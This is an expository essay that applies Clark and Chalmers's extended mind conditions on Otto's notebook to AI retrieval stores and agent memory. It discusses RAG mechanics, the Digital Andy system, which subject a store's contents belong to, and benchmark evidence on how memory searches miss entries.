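# The Clark–Chalmers conditions applied to AI retrieval stores and agent memory

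## What did Clark and Chalmers require of Otto's notebook?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's mind. Its standard statement is *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs. Their example was a man who relies on his notebook, can easily reach what is in it and trusts what he finds there.

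Philosophers have mostly debated the thesis as it applies to people. Language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to text, are a new kind of case. Many of them use a retrieval store, a body of information outside the trained model that supplies it with text or numerical vectors while it runs. The store may be a company's documents, an index of the web, a record of what a user said last month, or notes the system saved for later use. Engineers already call several of these "memory", and some cite Clark and Chalmers in support. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, use the conditions that the notebook met as a design target for AI systems. Whether "memory" is the right word depends on what those conditions were and why anyone should accept them.

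### Otto and Inga

Before introducing the notebook, Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris. A player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap, and can rotate the shape either in imagination or on the screen by pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all, which they would otherwise work out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes just as the computer does. They consider the implant's rotation part of the player's thinking, and ask what could then exclude the rotation on the screen, since the computation is the same and only its location differs.

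Clark and Chalmers propose a general test, the parity principle. If a part of the world functions as a process that we would call cognitive without hesitation if it went on in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark describes the principle as a rule of thumb and adds that the outer process need not resemble the inner one in its detailed workings. The principle is meant to prevent location from deciding in advance whether a process counts as cognitive.

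Clark and Chalmers use the notebook case to answer someone who accepts all this about processing but still holds that beliefs stay in the head. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls after a moment's thought that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this even before she thought about it. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional. A person has it even while asleep or busy with something else, and it can guide thought and action when needed. A belief that a person is thinking about at the moment is called occurrent. Most of a person's beliefs at any given time are dispositional.

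Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears of the same exhibition, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

Clark and Chalmers argue from how we explain what people do. Inga walked to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. The same explanation works for Otto, with the notebook entry in place of Inga's memory. Clark reports that the most common response is still that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about 53rd Street after he looked. He calls this the Otto 2-step. He answers that one could describe Inga in the same way, as believing that her memory held the address,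 consulting it, and then forming a belief about the street. Nobody does, because she ordinarily uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way. An explanation that brought the notebook into this walk would have to bring it into nearly everything else he does, and Clark and Chalmers call this taking "one step too many".

How much the argument proves depends on Otto's habits. When a tourist opens a guidebook once, "she believed that the address was in the book" helps explain why she opened that book and not another. A similar statement about Otto and his notebook adds nothing only because he always goes to the same place. Clark and Chalmers write that if Otto were consulting a book as a one-off, we would be much less likely to credit him with a standing belief. The conditions they list later therefore describe when it is fair to leave the notebook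 out of the explanation.

To isolate what the notebook contributes, Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inward who some time ago wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. Since nothing inside the two men differs, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in what they believe lies in the notebooks. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already used twins to argue that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Their twins behave identically because the difference between them is historical, whereas Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets.

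This experiment is easy to run with a language model by changing one entry in the store, leaving the model as it is, and comparing the answers. Like the Twin Otto case, a changed answer shows only that the entry affects behavior, which a mere input can also do. The tourist would also have gone to the wrong street if the guidebook had been wrong. Critics of the thesis have objected from early on that no amount of causal influence turns an input into a part of the mind.

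Clark and Chalmers argue that we should use the notion of belief in a way that counts Otto as a believer, whether or not ordinary English already does, because the notion then picks out something more unified and more useful in explanation. An opponent has to find a difference between Otto and Inga that matters, and they consider several candidates. Otto's notebook could be stolen, and he can't use it in the shower. They reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that she also loses access to her memories when she sleeps. Another difference is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga looks at nothing. They reply that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees his memories displayed in his visual field, and that this makes little difference to their being memories. They also invent a friend of Inga's, Lucy, to argue that someone can have a belief even if her link to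 memory is slow.

### The conditions

What makes belief talk apply so clearly to Otto? Clark and Chalmers name four features of his case, in this order:

1. The constancy condition: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, in that he rarely acts without consulting it where its information would be relevant.
2. The access condition: the information is directly available to him without difficulty.
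3. The endorsement condition: on retrieving the information, he automatically endorses it.
4. The past-endorsement condition: Otto consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers do not give the four conditions equal weight. Constancy, access and endorsement on retrieval "play a crucial role". Whether past endorsement is a criterion for belief is "arguable", since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. By parity, if Inga can believe things she never consciously accepted, it would be odd to require conscious acceptance from Otto. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook. This matters a great deal for AI systems, because most of the text in most retrieval stores comes from someone other than the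 system that reads it.

Clark and Chalmers list the features that make Otto's case a clear one. They do not claim that these features are jointly sufficient for belief, or that each is strictly necessary.

Constancy concerns how regularly a person uses a resource, and access concerns how easily they can get information from it. Someone may hardly ever open a well-indexed notebook, or may consult a chaotic one before every decision even though finding anything takes ten minutes. Clark and Chalmers illustrate the difference with a Filofax, a ring-bound personal organizer. If its owner sometimes answers a question with "I don't know" when the answer is in the Filofax, the information in it counts less clearly as part of his beliefs, however easy it would have been to look up. Khan and Lipizzi, who approach the conditions from an engineering perspective, read constancy and access largely as demands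 on speed, which a fast store can meet. But they note that constancy also has a usage clause, which speed alone cannot satisfy because it depends on whether the surrounding software or the model consults the store.

Constancy can be read in two ways, and the difference matters little for Otto but more for software. The word suggests a track record. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers allow for this but say that one could also state the condition in purely dispositional terms, as a matter of what Otto would do. On the dispositional reading, a system switched on this morning could satisfy constancy at once, provided it would consult its store whenever the store was relevant.

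Clark's version in *Memento's Revenge* has three conditions. The resource must be reliably available and typically invoked, so that Otto consults the notebook before saying that he doesn't know. What he retrieves must be "more-or-less automatically endorsed", meaning that he doesn't usually scrutinize it critically and trusts it about as much as something he recalls clearly from biological memory. And the information must be easily accessible when he needs it. This version omits the past-endorsement condition. Its first condition covers availability as well as use, which slightly blurs the line between constancy and access. Its endorsement condition now compares the subject's trust in the store with trust in their own recall.

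Clark judges that Otto's notebook and the brain implant meet the conditions, while a book in one's home library does not. Other people typically do not, though in rare cases they could. Mobile access to Google, he says, fails the endorsement condition. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers wrote that the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, adept with the technology and trusting. By the time Clark wrote about phones, ease of access was apparently no longer a problem, but a search engine still failed because a sensible person checks what it returns. A language model connected to a search engine has the same problem if it checks the results, and can avoid it only by accepting them unchecked, which is an uncomfortable way to meet the condition.

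Clark and Chalmers expect the notion of belief to apply less and less as cases lose the features of Otto's, with no sharp cutoff. Certain files on one's own computer may count as beliefs. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact of the matter about whether a belief is present, or the answer may depend on the standards that apply in the context where someone asks. A retrieval store could easily do well on one condition and badly on another, so a yes-or-no answer would leave out most of what we can learn about it by applying the conditions.

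### How a language model uses a store

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone. For example, it can name Paris as the capital of France without looking anything up.

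Everything else has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can use in one call: its instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and any supplied documents. The model retains none of this after the call, so ordinary software, called the scaffold, has to put back any text the next call needs. The scaffold builds the prompts, which are the inputs to the model, runs searches, and stores notes. An agent is a system in which the scaffold calls the model repeatedly, in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, until a task is done. The model acts by making a tool call, which is a request written in a fixed format, such as a search for a certain phrase. The scaffold carries out the request and puts the result into the context window for the next call.

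Khan and Lipizzi give three reasons why an agent needs a store however long its context window is. The model reprocesses the text in the window at every step, which uses compute each time. Models often miss facts in the middle of a long text. And an agent that runs long enough will overflow any window.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to connect a model to a store. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) credits it to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues and defines it as conditioning a model's output on external context that the system retrieves, most commonly documents written by people. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, traces the older effort to give neural networks an external memory to the Memory Networks of 2015, which learned to read and write external slots. Retrieval systems later showed that a model can draw on a store while it generates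 text, without retraining. Agents came next, including Reflexion (2023), which saved written criticisms of its own attempts at a task.

To see how RAG works, suppose the store is a typed copy of Otto's notebook and a user asks, "How do I get to the modern art museum?"

Software prepares the documents before anyone submits a query. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for an interface that the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, describes how software parses the documents, splits them into chunks, and then creates and stores an embedding of each chunk. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A vector database, or vector store, holds the embeddings and serves as an index to the text.

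When the question arrives, the scaffold has it embedded in the same way and looks for the stored vectors that lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and an entry's vector d:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the notebook holds three entries, "MoMA, 53rd Street" at (0.6, 0.8), "Guggenheim closes at six" at (1, 0), and "Dentist, Tuesday at ten" at (0.6, −0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The MoMA entry scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, the Guggenheim entry 0.8, and the dentist entry 0. The MoMA entry comes first although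 it shares no words with the question. This method is called semantic search, and OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide names finding such matches as its strength. Many systems add a keyword search to catch exact names and numbers.

The scaffold then puts the best few entries, here perhaps two, in the prompt next to the question, often with an instruction to answer from them. The model reads the whole prompt and replies that the museum is on 53rd Street. The search also returned the Guggenheim entry, so the model had to disregard it on its own.

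The search in this example ranks entries by closeness in meaning and doesn't check whether they are true, so the wrong address in Twin Otto's notebook, "MoMA, 51st Street", would score about as well as the right one. The model also very probably has the museum's address in its parametric memory, since the address is all over the web. Otto has no such second record, because he relies on the notebook to make up for his failing biological memory. A language model with a store is like someone with both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook, and if the two disagree, only experiments can show which one determines the answer.

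A store also helps a model only if the search returns the right entry. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review that borrows from the psychologist Donald Norman, describes a store as replacing the problem of recalling something with that of finding and recognizing it. The quality of the search therefore matters more than the size of the store.

Systems differ in what triggers a search. With always-on retrieval, the scaffold searches the store for every query, whether or not the model issues a search request. With model-initiated search, the model's tool calls determine when the store is searched and with what query. OpenAI describes its current file search this way, and Anthropic says that Claude's search of a user's past conversations uses RAG and also appears as tool calls. With injected memory, the scaffold places stored entries in the prompt at the start of a session or turn,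 so no search takes place when the information is needed. Always-on retrieval meets at least the letter of the constancy condition by design. Model-initiated search may not, because the model can respond "I don't know" when the answer is in the store, like the Filofax owner who says the same with the answer in his bag.

They also differ in who wrote the entries. A third-party corpus contains documents that the system did not write, such as manuals or web pages. Self-written notes are entries that an agent writes and saves for its own later use. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude can create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. Anthropic says the model checks this directory before it starts a task. This is roughly how Otto uses his notebook, since he both writes the entries and consults them later. The tool does not need embeddings.

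### Belief and quasi-belief

If a retrieval store held something like beliefs, they would have to be dispositional, as Otto's are. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary numerical states it goes through while handling an input. An entry in a retrieval store is outside the network, in neither its weights nor its activations, and affects the activations only once the scaffold has put it in the context window. If the argument from Otto carries over, the store is another place where dispositional attitudes could be. Clark's test is how stored information "is poised to guide reasoning" and behavior, and information doesn't have to be in the weights to meet it.

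Whether language models believe anything at all is a separate, unresolved question, and the answer depends on the theory of belief. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), pure interpretationism holds that a system has a belief if one can suitably interpret it as having that belief, which language agents plausibly satisfy. Daniel Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs to the system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Representationalists require the right kind of internal state. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says the word "belief" originally applies where someone engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts accordingly, for instance by looking into a pot to see whether it holds water. A simple chatbot cannot do that, but Shanahan thinks the need for caution in using the word lessens gradually as developers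 add capabilities.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests only whether models act as if they hold beliefs. It gives a model many different prompts about each of many cases and checks whether a single number per case, representing a hidden state of belief, is enough to reconstruct the model's responses. No such number will work if the responses are inconsistent with one another. The probabilities that models stated in words measured the hidden state fairly well, especially in highly capable models.

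For the comparison with Otto, it is enough to start with whether a system acts as if it believes something. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers) calls this quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. This definition is a stipulation and leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a Roomba robot vacuum with a map of an apartment has some. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks they are too easy to have to be of much use, and objects that one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs.

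The complaint that quasi-belief is too easy to attribute has some force against the notion as an account of what models are. It matters less here, because the conditions on Otto's notebook concern the role an entry plays, and we can ask about that role without deciding whether the system really believes anything. Still, showing that a system quasi-believes something at one moment does not show that the entry plays that role. A system that has just fetched "MoMA, 53rd Street" and answers accordingly quasi-believes, at that moment, that the museum is on 53rd Street, but so would a system that had looked the address up once and would never do so again. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto had his belief before he opened the notebook. The matching question for a language model is whether, before any search runs, the whole system is already disposed to answer, plan and act across a wide range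 of situations as something that believes the museum is on 53rd Street would.

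## Whose memory would the store be?

Each of Clark and Chalmers's conditions on the notebook refers to Otto. They did not have to specify the subject, because Otto was clearly the person using the notebook. With a language model, the subject could be the trained network, the conversation, or the network together with the software around it. The same store can meet the conditions for one of these and not for another.

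### Model, conversation or system

The bare model is the simplest candidate and the hardest to defend. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out three reasons Chalmers gives for rejecting it: a model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between conversations for any coherent description to fit it. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, since a service may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in different states, and one chip can process many people's conversations at once.

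Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based threads of memory. He first considers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever the hardware. But a service may switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length, and Chalmers wants the interlocutor to survive the switch. He therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances, each of which picks up the conversation history from the one before.

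On the thread view, a stored text already serves as memory, because the transcript connects one instance to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that connection is too weak to support anything that persists, and calls the persisting interlocutor an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model's internal states carry forward much more than the transcript does. As the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it caches numerical states that it uses to produce later tokens. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

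A new model cannot use the old model's cached states, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and may settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore hold that changing the model brings a new mind into the conversation, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

The remaining candidate is the model with its scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold. It points out that the whole system may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for instance, coordination failed without explicit steps of reasoning and verification, but play was reasonable with them. The textbook also likens a harness's storage to the notebook in the extended mind argument.

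Suppose a travel service keeps a file on each customer and puts it in the prompt at the start of every conversation. Three weeks ago, the assistant wrote in Maria's file that her sister lives in Leeds. Whose belief could this entry be?

The store could hardly be the bare model's memory. The same model runs in other products, where it answers Maria without the file, so it often acts without the entry when the entry would be relevant. The model would also have to believe everything in every other customer's file, even if one file lists a museum as open on Mondays and another lists it as closed.

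A thread does better on constancy and access, because the entry is in the context window from the first message to the last. But the thread began today, and an earlier thread wrote the entry. If past endorsement matters, today's thread is like someone who has inherited a notebook. On Beckmann and Butlin's preferred view, the same thing can happen within one conversation, when a new model takes over its predecessor's notes.

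The model with its scaffold most resembles Otto, because it wrote the entry, kept it, and consults it whenever Maria returns. It is also the candidate for which the file is least clearly outside the subject.

### Digital Andy

*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) applies the Otto case to Digital Andy, a working retrieval system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching his writings. Its model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and its scaffold was an application that the team wrote. The team tested it in December 2023, so we can infer little about current models from the quality of its answers. But most of the philosophical argument depends on how the parts are arranged, and that arrangement is still common.

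The store held 58 publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works). They came to nearly 980,000 words after the team removed notes, figures and reference lists. The team divided the text once into 7,931 paragraph chunks averaging 156 tokens, and again into 1,086 section chunks averaging 1,146 tokens. An embedding model computed a vector of 1,536 numbers for each chunk.

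For each question, the application fetched either the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections, depending on a setting. It measured nearness by squared Euclidean distance instead of the cosine. For vectors of length 1, the two measures give the same ranking, because

‖q − d‖² = 2 − 2(q · d)

and the distance is smallest where the cosine is largest. The application instructed GPT-3.5 to use the chunks and to impersonate Clark.

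Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions under four conditions. In two, it received paragraphs or sections from the store. In the other two, it received nothing from the store and was told either to be a helpful assistant, which was the default instruction, or to impersonate Clark. The team took the first answer to each question and compared the answers informally.

With the default instruction, the model could not answer a question about "wideware", a word Clark has used in his work, and when asked who Otto was, it commented on the Germanic origins of the name. With retrieval, it answered both questions correctly. But it also answered both correctly without retrieval when instructed to impersonate Clark. Clark's ideas were very likely in GPT-3.5's training data, and the default instruction did not elicit them.

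Another question was about Clark's cat, Lolo, and only the paragraph condition produced the right answer. The application's record of the chunks it fetched showed that the top-ranked paragraph, from a book Clark published in 2003, mentioned Lolo by name, while none of the sections returned by the other search mentioned the cat. Based on average chunk sizes, five sections contain about 5,700 tokens and 20 paragraphs about 3,100, so the section search probably gave the model more text, even though it missed the passage about Lolo. A single vector for a long passage tends to lose its details. The passage was in the store both times, much as Otto might have the right entry in his notebook and fail to find it.

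Smart and colleagues think Digital Andy looks at first like an extended system, because its ability to answer depends on material outside the network. They suggest that anyone who objects to calling a language model cognitive can speak of extended computation instead. They quote Clark using similar terms for differentiable neural computers, which are networks that work with an external data store. They then raise two problems for the comparison with Otto.

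### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because his own memory does not supply the address. GPT-3.5 could answer at least some of the questions without its store, so retrieval may have added little or nothing. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

Smart and colleagues respond by imagining that Inga, whose memory is as good as ever, uses a notebook just as Otto uses his. The entry guides her as it guides Otto, and they see no reason to treat the two cases differently merely because she could have remembered. They make the same point about someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper but may also be able to do it in their head. If working on paper is ever part of a person's thinking, the ability to do without it does not seem to stop it from being part of their thinking here.

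This reply requires Inga to use what she reads. If she looks at the page but ignores it and relies on memory, the notebook contributes nothing to her beliefs. Smart and colleagues give some evidence that GPT-3.5 did use the retrieved text. A few answers referred to the "retrieved information" even though the prompt had told the model not to mention it. Smart and colleagues also asked about the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why creatures that try to minimize surprise don't stay in dark, empty rooms. The impersonating model connected the puzzle to predictive processing, the theory of the brain that gives rise to it, when given sections from the store, but didn't mention the theory without them. One answer per question is weak evidence, but the Lolo case adds to it, because neither condition without retrieval produced any sign that Clark had a cat.

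The example of Inga's notebook works better for processes than for beliefs. Before she opens it, Inga already believes the museum is on 53rd Street, because she remembers it. If someone tore out the page, she would still know where to go, whereas Otto would not if he lost his. The entry may well be part of her reasoning today without constituting her standing belief.

Redundancy therefore has to be judged entry by entry. A suitably instructed GPT-3.5 would still have been disposed to say who Otto was if the team had deleted everything about him from Digital Andy's store, but it would have lost the disposition to mention the cat Lolo if they had deleted the paragraph about her. Smart and colleagues note that the problem would not have arisen with a store of unpublished writings. Many stores in current agents are similar. Van Duijn and colleagues include logs of past interactions in their list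 of what a harness keeps, and a model cannot have learned in training what a customer said last week.

### The agency problem

Otto opens the notebook himself, but in Digital Andy the application starts the search and the model only receives the result. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude from it that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

Their argument depends on which part calls which. The application accepts the question, fetches the text, calls the model, and displays the answer, while the model does not call the application. They ask why the application should belong to the model's extended processing when one could as easily say that the model belongs to the application's. In the standard examples of extended minds, a particular individual starts the process and is then affected by it, but GPT-3.5 does not start the search.

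In a footnote, Smart and colleagues say that not all of them agree about how much the agency problem matters and that the paper gives the lead author's view, so the verdict may not be Clark's own. The paper uses "Digital Andy" to mean the model together with the retrieved text when it describes how the team built the system, but the model alone when it argues that Digital Andy does not start the search. That argument therefore shows at most that the store is not part of the *model's* extended memory.

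The team also asked Digital Andy about a case in which someone called George, not Otto, looks things up. Its answer suggested that Otto could still have an extended mind. This is weak evidence, because the system was drawing on the literature whose implications were in dispute. Smart and colleagues themselves grant that Otto might keep his beliefs if George responds to his requests, or watches him and anticipates what he will need, but they doubt that the application relates to the model in any such way.

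Smart and colleagues take a different view of active RAG, in which the model can either rely on its parametric memory or call for a search. The model first attempts an answer, and a search follows if the probabilities it assigned to the tokens suggest that the answer will be poor. They think this deals with both problems, because the system searches only when the model's own knowledge is likely to fall short, and the model has some control over the search. They expect the agency problem to matter less as models gain the ability to use tools. By 2026, van Duijn and colleagues could treat it as standard for a harness to run the whole agent loop without human intervention, though how often models search when they should is a separate question.

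The scaffold still runs the search in these systems, but the model's processing now influences whether a search happens and often what it looks for. In Digital Andy, the application would have fetched the same chunks no matter which model it was about to call.

A subject probably doesn't have to start its own recall, since people often remember things without trying to. A smell brings back a kitchen from childhood, or someone mentions a colleague and an unanswered email comes to mind. If Inga hears the museum's name and "53rd Street" simply occurs to her, that is no reason to deny that she believed it all along. The parity principle then makes it hard to demand more of a system with a retrieval store. If something in Inga's head responded to every question she heard by bringing the 20 most similar passages to mind, we would probably call it a peculiar kind of memory.

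Involuntary recall differs from retrieval in Digital Andy because what occurs to Inga depends on the state she is in. The museum's name may bring its address to mind when she is planning a visit, and a quarrel she had there when she is not. Retrieval in Digital Andy depends on the user's words and the contents of the store, not on anything GPT-3.5 has computed. This is a better answer than saying that involuntary recall takes place in Inga's own brain, because the parity principle forbids treating location as decisive.

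This suggests a weaker requirement than the paper's. The subject does not have to start the search, but its current state should affect what it gets back. If the bare model is the subject, always-on retrieval that uses only the user's question fails this requirement, as does a file that the scaffold inserts before the model has processed anything. A search using a query the model wrote passes. A scaffold that builds its own query from the model's reasoning so far would also pass, even though the model did not start the search. George would pass too if he paid attention to Otto.

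### Taking the whole system as the subject

The agency problem disappears if the subject is the model together with the application, because whatever starts the search is then part of the subject. Smart and colleagues' own observation that everything begins and ends with the application is a reason to doubt that the model is the one remembering, but it leaves open whether the larger system remembers.

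Whether the store is internal depends on how much the system includes. One could draw the boundary around the model and the scaffold and leave the store outside. In Digital Andy, for example, OpenAI hosted the model and Supabase hosted the database. On that boundary, calling the database part of the system's memory is still a claim about extension, with the application in the role of Otto's eyes and hands. No such claim is needed if the boundary also includes the database. van Duijn and colleagues use both descriptions in one chapter. They compare a harness's storage to Otto's notebook, and later say that when an agent keeps and consults a map or a notes file, the resulting model of the world belongs to the system and not to the language model.

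Putting a store inside the system's boundary does not make its contents memories, however. Suppose a medical chip under Inga's skin records her blood type, which she has never learned. The chip is inside her, but she has no belief about her blood type. Likewise, a database that the scaffold never searches doesn't affect what the system does, even if every diagram of the system includes it. Whether an entry works like a belief depends on how the rest of the system uses it. So we still need the conditions for an internal store, as conditions on how the system's parts work together.

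We risk choosing the subject to get the verdict we want. Beckmann and Butlin list some independent criteria from Chalmers. Whatever we are talking to should process our inputs and produce the outputs, persist through the conversation, and form a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones we attribute to it in our theories. The travel service as a whole, with all of its customers' files, does badly on coherence for the same reason as the bare model. A system of the model, the scaffold and Maria's file alone does much better.

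The smaller system also better explains what the assistant does. If it suggests that Maria take a train to Leeds for the weekend of her sister's birthday, the natural explanation is that it already believed her sister lived there. Neither the bare model nor a thread that began this morning had that belief before receiving the file. Clark and Chalmers made the same kind of argument about Otto. The resulting subject is strange, though, because the service has as many of them as it has customers, they all share one model, and Maria could hold two conversations with hers at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single, clearly correct way to count minds in language models, and that a model may host more than one kind of mind.

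The choice of subject also affects which experiments are relevant. A test that gives a bare model a passage shows how the model uses the text, but not whether a scaffold would have retrieved it. Van Duijn and colleagues find that researchers have begun to study the internal representations of bare models, while the evidence on models running in a scaffold is sparse and almost entirely behavioral.

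## Is the information available without difficulty?

If the travel assistant's model, its scaffold and Maria's file count as one system, the access condition requires that this system can get at the entries in the file without difficulty. That can mean that the store is online when the system needs it, responds quickly, or returns the right entry for a search. A store can do well on one of these and badly on another, just as Otto could have his notebook in his hand, turn the pages quickly, and still not find the entry for the museum.

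Being online is the easiest requirement to meet. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognition has to be portable, because a person always has their brain with them but can lose or unplug anything else. They reply that the coupling only has to be reliable. A calculator or Filofax that is generally there when its owner needs it is reliable enough, and a memory module plugged into someone's brain would do cognitive work while it was connected. On this view, an occasional outage at a cloud database matters no more than Otto being without his notebook in the shower. They would see a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto could use its information, because the entries could not then guide what he does.

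A store that loses entries has a similar problem even if it never goes offline. In early runs of an experiment by Khan and Lipizzi, entries that an agent saved in the same turn could receive the same identifier and overwrite one another. This destroyed 47% of what the agents saved until Khan and Lipizzi fixed the software.

### How a search misses an entry

Searches often fail to find the needed information even when the store is online and intact. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested nine memory systems on 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. The systems combined three ways of writing entries with three ways of searching them, and each search gave the model five entries. Depending on the system, the model lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of all questions. It answered wrongly despite having at least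 one relevant entry on only 4% to 8%.

Some of those failures occurred because a summary had left out the detail in question. But three of the systems stored the full raw conversation, and an ordinary embedding search of it still failed on 15.8% of questions. The best system cut the failures to 11.4% by pooling the results of an embedding search and a keyword search and having a second language model pick five. Yuan and colleagues tested one answering model on one set of conversations, so the percentages may not hold for other models or conversations. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a tool call from memory, also found missed retrieval to be the largest category of error, even in strong memory systems.

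Some misses occur because an embedding search tends to return entries on the same topic as the question, whether or not they answer it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The model was asked whether she would write one from a coastal resort far away. The search returned an entry about "certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection, and the model answered "maybe". In a case from *MemTrace* (2026), a search for the number of bird species someone had seen returned an old count of 27 but not the later entry that updated it to 32.

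Keyword search has a different weakness, which is that it can miss documents that use synonyms for the search terms. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) replaced words in a set of documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a standard keyword method, fell by more than 89%, and the score of one embedding model fell by 38.9%.

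Neither method helps much when an entry is relevant to a question but doesn't resemble it. If a user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, the allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but neither the request nor the entry mentions almonds. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 such cases for *Keep It InMind*. They inserted each fact into a long simulated conversation, continued the conversation for 38 more sessions, and then asked one question that named the fact and one that depended on it without naming it.

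Most of the six memory systems the researchers tested did very well on the direct questions, and one answered all of them. On the indirect questions, none of the six applied the fact more than 14.4% of the time, while a plain embedding search reached 16.0%. The same model applied the fact 84.0% of the time when the researchers put it in the prompt. The model could connect macarons with almonds, but it saw only the entries the search had already chosen. The researchers deliberately used hard cases, discarding 700 of 1,000 candidates because the entry obviously matched the question. The results therefore show how badly a search can fail on such questions, but not how often users ask them.

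This failure matters for the comparison with Otto because a dispositional belief should influence behavior in more than one kind of situation. Someone who believes that a friend is allergic to nuts may slip up over macarons once, but we expect the belief to affect what she cooks, orders and buys for him. If a system brings up the allergy only when asked about allergies, it is disposed to report the fact and to do little else with it.

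Chunk size also affects what a search finds. Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, measured how often the top-ranked chunk contained the answer. On a set of technical support questions, one embedding model succeeded 4.9% of the time with chunks of 64 tokens and 61.9% with chunks of 1,024. On factual questions about Wikipedia articles, the same change lowered its success from 64.2% to 38.6%. The technical answers averaged 47 tokens, so a short chunk would often split one, whereas the Wikipedia answers averaged four and could get lost in a long chunk, as Clark's cat did in Digital Andy. More elaborate chunking methods do not reliably help. Caspari, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight methods and found that the best one depended on the embedding model, the documents, the size of the store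 and the measure of success.

A search also returns a fixed number of entries, and some questions need a particular combination of them. Weller and colleagues proved that embeddings of a given length cannot produce every combination. Suppose a store has n entries, each with a vector of d numbers, and a search returns k of them. Suppose also that the right k entries must beat all the others by a similarity of at least 2γ. Every set of k entries then needs a question vector of its own, and any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Only so many fit into a space of d dimensions, which gives

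C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. With a million entries and γ = 0.1, vectors need at least 12 numbers to allow for every pair of entries, and at least 3,296 to allow for every set of 1,000.

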